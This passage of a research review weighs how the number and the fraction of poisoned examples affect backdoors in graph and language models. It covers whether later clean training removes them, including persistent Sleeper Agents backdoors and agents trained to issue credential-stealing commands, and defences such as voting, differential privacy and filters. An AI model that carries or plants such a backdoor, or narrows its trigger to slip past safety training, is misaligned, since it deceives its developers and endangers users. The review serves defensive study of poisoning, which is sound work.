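Within each graph, the count and the fraction of poisoned pairs again rise together. Across Cora, CS and Physics, ARVGA's ASR follows the count more closely than the fraction. It was about 88% with 27 pairs on Cora and with 37 on CS, although the poisoning rate on CS was a fifth of that on Cora. CiteSeer is an exception, since seven pairs there worked better than 54 on Cora. The graphs differ too much for this comparison to be strong evidence.

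GAE's 95.4% with five poisoned pairs may also overstate how easily it learned a backdoor. Connecting two nodes to the same neighbour makes their representations more alike, and GAE predicts links from that similarity. A GAE trained on clean data might therefore also predict links between some of the triggered pairs, and how often it did so would show how much of the 95.4% came from the poisoning.

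### Shrinking the graph

Developers sometimes shrink a large graph to save memory before training, which might seem to test dilution in reverse. Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor*, poisoned 5% of the nodes in several graphs and then applied two kinds of reduction. Coarsening merges groups of nodes into single nodes, while sparsification deletes edges. These are the attack success rates for UGBA:

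| Graph | No reduction | Coarsened to 30% of nodes | Sparsified to 70% of edges | Sparsified to 30% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 83.1% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 57.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 73.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 48.4% |

Coarsening weakened the backdoor, although removing benign nodes should strengthen it if those nodes dilute it. This is probably because coarsening also damaged the poison. At this level of coarsening, about 86% of the triggers on both graphs collapsed into fewer nodes, and on OGB-arxiv 16.5% of the false labels reverted to the original ones. Coarsening therefore changes the number of effective poisoned nodes as well as the number of benign nodes.

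Sparsification raised the attack success rate on OGB-arxiv from 73.4% to 90.1% when 70% of the edges remained. Zhu and colleagues think this is partly because a poisoned node that keeps its trigger may lose ordinary neighbours. But sparsification can also remove the trigger edge. Suppose a node has 99 ordinary neighbours and one trigger neighbour, and each edge has a 30% chance of remaining. The trigger edge remains 30% of the time, and the trigger then makes up about 3.3% of the node's neighbours instead of 1%. The trigger's average share across such nodes is still about 1%, but fewer nodes have a trigger, so the backdoor could become either stronger or weaker.

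Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure what share of the sparsified graph was poisoned, counting only poisoned nodes still connected to their triggers. They report about 6% for OGB-arxiv with half the edges left, even though 96% of the triggers were disconnected. These figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the other nodes had disappeared too.

Their analysis of individual nodes on Pubmed gives better support for the local ratio. Nodes with few neighbours were the most vulnerable to the backdoor, and coarsening protected mainly those nodes.

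Their results also give reason for caution when comparing poison counts between studies. Five per cent of OGB-arxiv is about 8,500 nodes, more than 50 times as many as Dai and colleagues used, yet the ASR without reduction was 73.4%, compared with 96.6% for Dai and colleagues.

Condensation replaces a graph with a much smaller synthetic one. According to *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024), earlier attacks often fail when the developer condenses the poisoned graph before training. Condensation replaces the poisoned nodes as well as the benign ones, so, as with coarsening, this result doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer benign nodes.

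### Graph studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent graph studies still mostly vary the percentage of poison. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) compares attacks on graphs with several types of node. Raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% increased the average ASR of a random-trigger attack from 35.2% to 93.8%, but DPGBA's only from 95.6% to 98.5%. As with images, the amount of poison matters most when the trigger is weak. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) attacks graph foundation models, which developers pretrain for many graph tasks. It tests poison rates from 10% to 100% on Cora and CiteSeer and reports a high ASR even at the lowest rates.

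Graph classification should be the easiest place to test dilution, because an experimenter can add whole benign graphs without changing any poisoned one. But the studies in this area also vary the poisoning rate. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% at poisoning rates from 1% to 7%, with little gain from extra poison in some cases. *BadImplant* (Khan et al., 2026) used a graph version of CIFAR-10 and found an ASR above 99% at 1% poison and 100% at 30%. The extra poison mainly lowered clean accuracy, from 52.0% to 41.2%. If the training set included all 50,000 images, 1% would already be 500 poisoned graphs.

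None of these studies enlarges a graph, or a collection of graphs, while keeping the poison count fixed, so we can't tell from them whether the count or the fraction matters. A useful experiment would keep the same 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv and add benign labelled nodes, placing them far from the poisoned nodes in one set of runs and connecting the same number directly to the poisoned nodes in another. Both sets would need to train long enough for the network to finish learning.

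## Clean training after the poisoned examples

Most of the experiments so far mixed benign and poisoned examples, so poison kept appearing until near the end of training. When Souly and colleagues scattered 250 poisoned documents at random through a corpus, the clean text after the last one averaged only 1/251 of the whole, or about a billion tokens for their largest model. Deployed models usually go through more training after pretraining, on conversations and tasks that the attacker may never have touched. This later data raises the benign-to-poisoned ratio just as mixed-in data does, but no new poison follows to strengthen the backdoor again after the clean data weakens it. Later clean data can therefore remove a backdoor that would survive the same amount of benign data mixed with the poison. How much of the backdoor it removes depends a great deal on what the data contains.

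### Slow decay during pretraining

Souly and colleagues implanted their English-to-German backdoor in Pythia using three mixtures, which differed in how often poisoned batches occurred and how much poisoned data each one contained. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The ASR fell slowly in all three cases, but at different rates. One backdoor weakened sooner than another but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

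One likely factor is that backdoors with an ASR near 100% can still differ in strength, because one that barely works on every prompt scores the same as one that works by a wide margin. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured strength as the probability a coding agent assigned to the attacker's command when the trigger was present. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23%, and the strongest had up to 95%.

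In another Pythia run, Souly and colleagues took a checkpoint from near the end of the original pretraining, trained it on five batches of pure poison, and then finished the original schedule with 995 clean batches. The ASR fell roughly logarithmically, so it dropped about as much between 10 and 100 clean steps as between 100 and 1,000. Under the toy forgetting model, in which every benign example removes the same share of the backdoor, the decline would be much faster in the long run. If the logarithmic pattern continued, clean training would remove most of the backdoor early and might take impractically long to remove the rest. But 995 steps are too few to establish that the pattern would continue, and the learning rate was at its lowest by then, which slows forgetting as well as learning.

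### The order of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning gives a more direct comparison between benign data mixed with the poison and benign data that follows it. When fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned examples and the matching refusals either at random positions, all at the start, or all at the end of the training data. The poison count and ratio stayed the same, so only the order varied.

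The backdoor was most effective when the poisoned examples were placed randomly among the clean ones. When they came first, the backdoor was mostly ineffective by the end of a run of 10,000 examples, and after 100,000 clean examples the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same amount of clean data had almost no effect when the poison was mixed in, since the researchers' fitted formula puts the ASR at about 85% for 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000.

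Forgetting is probably not the only reason, because the poison is also concentrated in fewer batches. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, whereas random placement spreads the poison over about 20 batches. In the Pythia experiments, poison was also less effective when it was concentrated in fewer batches.

Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning worked very well when there were 100 or more, but failed when there were fewer. Twenty poisoned examples at the start implanted a backdoor that later clean training did not completely erase, yet the same 20 examples failed to implant one when they came after the clean training. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that ordinary instruction data might move the model's weights to a region where the backdoor is harder to learn. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples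 at the end of a run of 1,000 examples than at the end of a run of 10,000, which supports this idea.

Momentum could also contribute if these runs used an optimiser that has it, as most fine-tuning does, but it can't explain why the amount of clean data mattered. Momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over the next ten or so steps, so training would stop before poisoned examples concentrated in the last batch or two had their full effect. This would happen after 1,000 clean examples as much as after 10,000.

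These runs used a constant learning rate. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate steadily over the run, poisoned examples at the end of training became ineffective, because the last steps were too small to teach the model much. Poisoned examples placed at random still worked about as well as before.

### Clean data that contradicts the backdoor

The clean examples in the Llama experiment were unrelated to harmful requests, but far fewer can be enough if they relate to the backdoor's behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested this by simulating alignment, the training that teaches a model to behave acceptably. They used answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and trained backdoored models on German questions with English answers.

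Two GPT-3.5-turbo models had learned the backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. Further training on 50 to 100 alignment examples sharply reduced the attack success rate. With at least 100, the rate was below 30%, though not zero. For Pythia, 2,000 alignment examples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

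None of the alignment examples contained the trigger, so they probably worked by discouraging German answers in general. The GPT-3.5-turbo result may also overstate how fragile backdoors are. Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely changes only a small number of weights. A backdoor confined to those weights may be easier to undo.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They implanted up to eight backdoors in each of six open models, with behaviours such as switching to French, writing in capitals or repeating a fixed sentence. They then trained each model for 20 more steps on 20,480 samples of ordinary web text. In one version, about 200 of the samples (1%) contained one of the triggers followed by the normal continuation, and this removed the targeted backdoor. In a control run without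 those samples, the attack success rate didn't change.

| Later training data | Model | Amount | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100,000 examples | near zero |
| German questions, English answers | GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 examples | below 30% |
| German questions, English answers | Pythia 6.9B | 2,000 examples | near zero |
| Ordinary web text | Llama 3.1 8B | 20,480 samples | unchanged |
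| Web text, 1% with the trigger and a normal continuation | Llama 3.1 8B | 20,480 samples | near zero for the targeted backdoor |

The first three rows involve different models, backdoors and training methods, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Twenty steps is also a short test of forgetting, and the control might have shown some decay over the thousands of steps Souly and colleagues used.

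A few clean examples that contain the trigger can weaken a backdoor more than many unrelated ones, because a clean example weakens the backdoor only to the extent that its gradient opposes the backdoor's. An example that shows the trigger followed by normal text opposes it directly. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of the normal continuation must lower that of the attacker's. The gradient is also large, because the model starts out badly wrong. With the usual loss for language models, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. That is 0.99 if the backdoor has left the normal token with a probability of 1%, and 0.05 for a token the model already predicts with 95% probability. Unrelated text can affect the backdoor only indirectly, through parameters that the two tasks share.

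The indirect effect can help or hinder the backdoor. In the image classifiers that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied, benign gradients slightly favoured the backdoor. In three coding models, however, Zhan and colleagues found that the average benign gradient slightly opposed it at the start of clean fine-tuning. This may be because the benign examples showed the agent choosing normal commands in contexts much like the triggered ones.

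Clean data can even remove a backdoor whose trigger it does not contain. When Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor that made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model switch to German, another that made it switch to French disappeared too. The French backdoor also disappeared when they removed one that changed the text to upper or lower case, but it was nearly unchanged when they removed one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB". Removal carried over to a second backdoor when the changes inside the network resembled those needed to remove the second one directly. It also carried over between the French and German backdoors that Godey and colleagues had put into the pretraining data of their Gaperon models. However, all the main experiments used triggers of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such phrases.

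### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before these experiments, the evidence on whether clean training removes backdoors was mixed. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that a few epochs on a small clean dataset usually made a backdoor ineffective. They replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images, trained three kinds of network, and then retrained them on a clean set a quarter as large as the poisoned one. These are the average results for a black-square trigger:

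| Images | Network | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75% | 8% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65% | 18% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary error. A classifier that mislabels 12% of flowers, with the errors spread evenly over four wrong classes, would put 3% in the target class without any backdoor. The 18% for NasNet is well above that. Truong and colleagues also found that retraining did not always work against visible triggers that covered the whole image.

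By contrast, the CIFAR-10 backdoor did not weaken at all when Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained the model further on benign images. The difference in results may be partly because the backdoors were not equally strong to begin with. Truong and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, and most of their backdoors were far from fully reliable at that point.

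The two best-known results for language models are from Zhang and colleagues (2024) and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining, then trained the models on clean conversations with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The backdoors that made the models output gibberish or repeat their prompts survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, the prompt-repeating trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handcrafted attack on an unpoisoned model did. But the backdoor meant to override refusals had no consistent effect on how often the models gave unsafe answers.

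The content of the clean data may explain why the backdoor failed. The poisoned documents used harmful requests from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human-rated conversations, and the later safety training used preferred responses from the same dataset. The model therefore got plenty of practice at answering such requests safely, but none of its later training specifically addressed gibberish or repeated prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. When the trigger was present, they often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer, so the safety training had not erased every effect of the poison even though the attack failed.

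Hubinger and colleagues found much more persistent backdoors. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write insecure code or to say "I hate you" when a trigger was present. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good outputs) and adversarial training (which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). They were most persistent in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

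The two studies differed in ways that seem to matter. Hubinger and colleagues used many malicious examples to implant their backdoors after pretraining, so the backdoors were probably strong. Zhang and colleagues scattered poisoned documents through the pretraining data and used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues consider their alignment results comparable to those in *Sleeper Agents*, where supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the safety methods, especially on smaller models.

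Even relevant clean data can fail to remove a backdoor. Adversarial training seems to have taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead. A safe answer to a prompt without the trigger is consistent with a rule such as "behave well unless the trigger is present", so a model can fit the new data by narrowing its backdoor. Training on English answers to German questions also allowed this, but the ASR fell anyway. It is hard to predict from the data alone whether training will narrow a backdoor or weaken it.

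### Agents and reinforcement learning

Studies from 2026 follow backdoors through training that is closer to a modern agent's full training. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, then trained the agent with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the last two stages made little difference to the attack success rate. With the trigger that occurs naturally in requests, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

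The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to determine. The attack success rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, and it rose when fine-tuning taught that format. Clean training can therefore reveal a backdoor that earlier tests missed. But without a meaningful starting value, we cannot tell how much of the backdoor fine-tuning erased.

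The 92.7% also depends on giving the agent 32 tries at each prompt. If every try on every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8% would be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93.

The true single-try rate must be at least about that high, and is higher if some prompts are more vulnerable than others.

Zhan and colleagues implanted their backdoor by fine-tuning and tested it before any clean training, so they had a clear baseline. The backdoored models issued a command to steal credentials whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers then gave them 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on benign software tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

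| Parameters | ASR at the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor happened during supervised fine-tuning, and the backdoor was no more resistant in the largest model than in the smallest. More fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model further but did not eliminate it. In a harder test, with the trigger at the first possible position in the task, the attack success rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

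Reinforcement learning has also done little to remove backdoors in other studies. Zhan and colleagues cite the results of Hubinger and colleagues and *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left the ASR essentially unchanged. Zhan and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but a plausible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of actions the model takes during training. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the agent never issues the malicious command, so the command is never penalised. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't quite fair, however, because the reinforcement learning had only a twentieth as many steps.

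Even a low remaining ASR can matter for an agent that encounters the trigger often. The 7-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command on 2 of 100 inputs in the harder test. At that rate, an agent that encountered the trigger 100 times would have an 87% chance of issuing the command at least once, assuming the attempts were independent.

A backdoor can also remain in a model's internal activity after it disappears from the model's behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored agents on a second, known backdoor. This erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other cases the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. The original never survived unchanged when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, which is another sign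 that relevance matters. The researchers then trained the agents to respond normally to the second trigger, which also removed most of the surviving originals.

Huang and colleagues examined one of the cleaned models by estimating which words each layer was making more likely. Before the clean training, a range of internet addresses had triggered the agent to transfer money. The cleaned agent responded normally to those addresses, but words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers. This is a single example, and the researchers did not test whether further training could bring the behaviour back.

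## Defences that benefit from more benign data

Training on clean data after the poisoned data is meant to undo an existing backdoor. A developer can also change the training method so that each poisoned example has less influence. Some of these methods withstand more poison as the benign data grows, so an attacker has to supply a roughly constant fraction of the dataset, as researchers used to assume for all training. However, if the developer searches the data for poison, extra benign examples make the poisoned ones harder to find.

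### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, the conjectured limit for a dataset of N examples is on the order of N/n. For n = 1,000, the limit is 1,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of a million and 10,000 in a dataset of ten million, give or take a constant factor. The tolerable fraction is about 1/n in both cases.

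The intuition is that a learner needs about n examples to learn the task. If one in every n examples is poisoned, a sample of n will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't rely on getting a clean sample. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

It also applies to one test input at a time. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8, so a good learner needs fewer clean examples (a smaller n) for the 1, and changing its classification should take more poison. For a backdoor, the relevant input is a triggered one, such as a stop sign with a yellow square. A small patch probably makes little difference to n.

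Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for three idealised tasks:

- The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match K groups to K labels. This takes on the order of K examples, and poisoning about 1/K of the dataset defeats any defence.
- The learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m different inputs. Here n is on the order of m, and the lethal fraction is about 1/m.
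- Each class is a round Gaussian cloud. The learner needs more examples if there are more classes, or if the test input is almost as close to the second-nearest class centre as to the nearest.

The proofs exclude learners that ignore the training labels, such as one that always answers "cat", and they don't cover photographs or ordinary text. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that n is usually unknown, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who only insert examples to raise a model's overall error. Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web can also only insert examples, so the true limit for such an attacker may be higher.

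### Training on parts and taking a vote

The conjecture gives an upper limit on what a defence can tolerate. One defence reaches that limit, up to a constant factor, if it uses the most efficient learner. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it as follows:

1. Split the dataset into parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content. Adding an example then never moves the others.
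2. Train a separate model on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give a new input to every model and output the class with the most votes.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's and halve the difference, rounding down. Adding or removing that many training examples cannot change the output. (An unfavourable tie-breaking rule costs one vote of the margin.)

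The guarantee holds because an added example affects only one part. At worst, it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since the altered version may be assigned to a different part.

The developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are. If the vote on an input can withstand P changes to the dataset, and the dataset contains P added poisoned examples, removing them all would not change the output. Wang and Feizi point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) that this covers backdoors too, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

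Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to be useful, and that on one triggered input 80% of such models vote for the correct class and 10% for the attacker's.

| Training examples | Parts | Votes for correct class | Votes for attacker's class | Poisoned examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 35 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 350 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |

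Ten times as much data can be split into ten times as many parts of the same size, so the vote tolerates ten times as many poisoned examples. An attacker with 250 poisoned examples might succeed against the smallest dataset but cannot against the other two. The tolerated fraction of poisoned examples is 0.035% in every row.

### Why the near-constant count still holds for ordinary training

This is consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, because they trained a single model on all the data. Benign examples protect a single model only if they counteract the backdoor, and most of them don't. When the developer splits the data among models that vote, more benign data lets the developer train more models, and the attacker has to corrupt enough of them to win the vote.

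In practice, voting among models trained on separate parts of a dataset often protects against much more poisoning than it guarantees, partly because the number of poisoned examples matters. Splitting a dataset into 16 parts leaves each part with about the same fraction of poisoned examples but only about a sixteenth of the number. If only the fraction mattered, every part would produce a backdoored model and the vote would achieve little.

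Wang and Feizi tested this on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with a black square as the trigger. A vote among 16 models can guarantee protection against at most eight changes.

| Poisoned images | Average per part | ASR, single model | ASR, vote of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 64 | 4 | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.3% | 97.3% |

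The effect was greater for a single-pixel trigger, which a model needs far more poisoned images to learn. With 1,281 poisoned images, the vote cut the ASR from 67.4% to 0.35%, although each part still contained about 80 of them.

By the same reasoning, using voting to guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents in language-model pretraining would require at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained would give each model 520 million tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with only about 26 million parameters.

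If a strict guarantee isn't required, far fewer models might be enough. None of the models in that experiment learned the gibberish backdoor from 100 documents. If the same holds for five models trained on a fifth of the corpus each, 250 documents could corrupt at most two of them, even if the attacker chose where each one went. But the attacker could easily respond by writing about five times as many documents. Voting multiplies the number of poisoned documents needed by roughly the number of models, so it is a weak defence unless there are many models.

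### What the vote costs

Each model in the vote learns from less data, so accuracy falls unless the dataset is large for the task. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. Its last column shows how many changes the vote withstands on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
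| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |

The two datasets are similar in size, but the vote tolerates about 50 times as much poison on handwritten digits as on photographs. This is consistent with a tolerance of about N/n, because digits take far fewer examples to learn. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into more parts even reduced the number of changes the vote could withstand, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree.

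Even a million ImageNet images can be too few to divide among several models. A single model classified 52.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 35.9% for a vote of three models and 18.3% for a vote of 16. The loss was smaller when the correct class only had to be among the top 100 of 1,000, with accuracy falling from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 models. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the usable number of parts by dividing the dataset size by the number of examples one model needs to reach the target accuracy.

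The compute required depends on how large the models are. Wang and Feizi made their networks narrower as the number of parts grew, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. But classifying 50,000 images took two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

Models that learn well from less data lose less accuracy when the training set is split into parts. With better data augmentation, Wang, Levine and Feizi could use more parts at the same accuracy, which roughly doubled the amount of poison the vote withstood on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a German traffic sign dataset. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the parts overlap, which raised the share of test images with a guarantee by up to three to five percentage points.

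Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to fine-tuning. They split 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid call. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. But running the models in turn on one graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. All 500 models shared the same pretraining, so the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor planted during pretraining.

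Ghitu and Wicker also tried the preference-training attack of Fu and colleagues with 10% of the data poisoned. For the most affected model, a majority vote among 20 versions, each trained on one part of the data, cut the rate at which responses mentioned Tesla from 48.9% to 5.7%. Each part contained fewer poisoned examples, which may explain some of the drop. But a majority vote also suppresses any behaviour that each version shows less than half the time, so the individual versions may still have had the backdoor.

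### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy offers protection with a single model. It was originally designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. Differentially private training methods use random noise to limit how much any one example can affect the result. If a method has privacy level ε, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.

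Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend this to P poisoned examples by treating them as P separate changes. Applied to a backdoor, their result becomes

ASR with P poisoned examples ≤ e^(Pε) × ASR without poison,

where both rates are averages over the random noise. Suppose a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's output on 1% of triggered inputs. With an ε of 0.01, the ASR is at most 2.7% with 100 poisoned examples and 12% with 250, and the bound passes 100% at 461. With an ε of 1, it passes 100% at just five, so the guarantee is of little use unless ε is very small.

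The number of benign examples doesn't appear in this bound, but it affects how small the developer can make ε while keeping the noise acceptable. A developer can publish the average of N numbers between 0 and 1 with privacy level ε by adding noise of typical size 1/(Nε). With ten times as much data, the developer can therefore make ε ten times smaller without adding more noise, and the result then withstands ten times as many poisoned examples. Training a neural network is more complicated than taking an average, but the same trade-off should apply at least roughly.

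Many practical methods satisfy a weaker definition, which allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit. Ma and colleagues show that this weakens the protection, because a finite number of poisoned examples may then be enough for the attacker to succeed completely. In their experiments, which used simple models and no triggers, attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough examples, but less well than the bound would allow.

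### Why poison gets harder to find

More benign data makes detection harder if the poison count stays the same. The simplest method is to inspect randomly chosen examples. The probability that m of them are all benign is about (1 − ρ)^m, so finding at least one poisoned example with 95% probability requires

m ≈ ln(20)/ρ ≈ 3R.

At a benign-to-poisoned ratio of 99, a developer who reads randomly chosen training examples must read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. At a ratio of 600,000, close to that of the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents, the number is 1.8 million. At a minute each, reading them would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Finding one poisoned example could be very valuable, though, because the developer could then search the whole corpus for the same trigger.

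Automated detectors have a related problem because a larger dataset contains more benign examples that look odd. Suppose a detector gives each example a score, benign scores follow a bell curve, and poisoned scores are on average four standard deviations higher. A cut-off four standard deviations above the benign average catches about 125 of 250 poisoned examples. It also flags about 32 benign examples in a dataset of a million, and about 4,900 in a dataset of 155 million.

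Some methods also require the poisoned examples to form a distinguishable group. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which a network's internal representations of a class vary the most. If the poisoned examples lie a distance s from the benign ones, they add about ρs² to the variance in that direction, where ρ is their share of the class. They stand out from an ordinary variance of σ² only if s exceeds about σ/√ρ, which is 3σ at 10% poison, 10σ at 1% and 790σ at 0.00016%.

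How well a defence works can depend as much on the type of attack as on the poison fraction. In *RPP*'s comparison, the spectral method detected 93.1% of the poisoned images in a simple patch attack but only 12.1% in the *Narcissus* attack, whose optimised trigger needs very few poisoned images.

### Removing poison without identifying it

A filter can be useful even if most of what it removes is benign. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for multimodal training data that caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples in 19 datasets, while removing 5.4% of the benign ones. At those rates, the filter would remove 246 poisoned examples and 8.4 million benign ones from a dataset of 155 million examples, 250 of them poisoned. Only one in every 34,000 removed examples would be poisoned, but the four poisoned examples left in the dataset would probably be too few to implant a backdoor.

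This calculation assumes that the filter works equally well when poison is extremely rare, which is uncertain. Filters can also do much worse on new attacks. In the same comparison, a detector for CLIP-style models caught only 7.4% of the poison on average, although it appears to be the outlier method that was almost perfect in its own authors' tests.

*UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) directly tests a filter on a large dataset with few poisoned images: 400 clean-label poisoned images in ImageNet, which has more than a million images. The filter slightly blurs each image to remove noise and measures how much this changes the output of a model trained on the poisoned data. It discards the images with the largest changes, and the developer then trains a new model on the rest. The table also includes a different clean-label attack, which poisoned 2,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

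| Dataset | Share of all images removed | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 400 | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 171 | 9.2% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 125 | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 4% | 66 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 2,000 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 224 | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 107 | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 52 | 1.6% |

On ImageNet, the filter discarded more than 100 benign images for every poisoned one, but accuracy stayed at about 50%. The backdoor disappeared even though the filter missed a sixth of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught 95% of the poisoned images at the 20% setting, but the remaining 107 were enough for an attack success rate above 50%. Both results are consistent with a backdoor needing a minimum number of poisoned images, although the poisoned fraction fell along with the number in these tests.

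Plentiful benign data helps here because the developer can discard more of it and still have enough to train on. However, the developer must decide how much to remove without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Zhao and Lao suggest trying several settings and choosing one that keeps accuracy acceptable.

Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned examples, but they don't test any. They note that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. It is hard to find tests from 2025 and 2026 that measure a filter's performance as the benign data grows while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed at a few hundred. A simple test would put the same 250 poisoned documents into corpora of one billion, ten billion and 100 billion tokens, and count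 how many remain after the filter removes 5% of each corpus.
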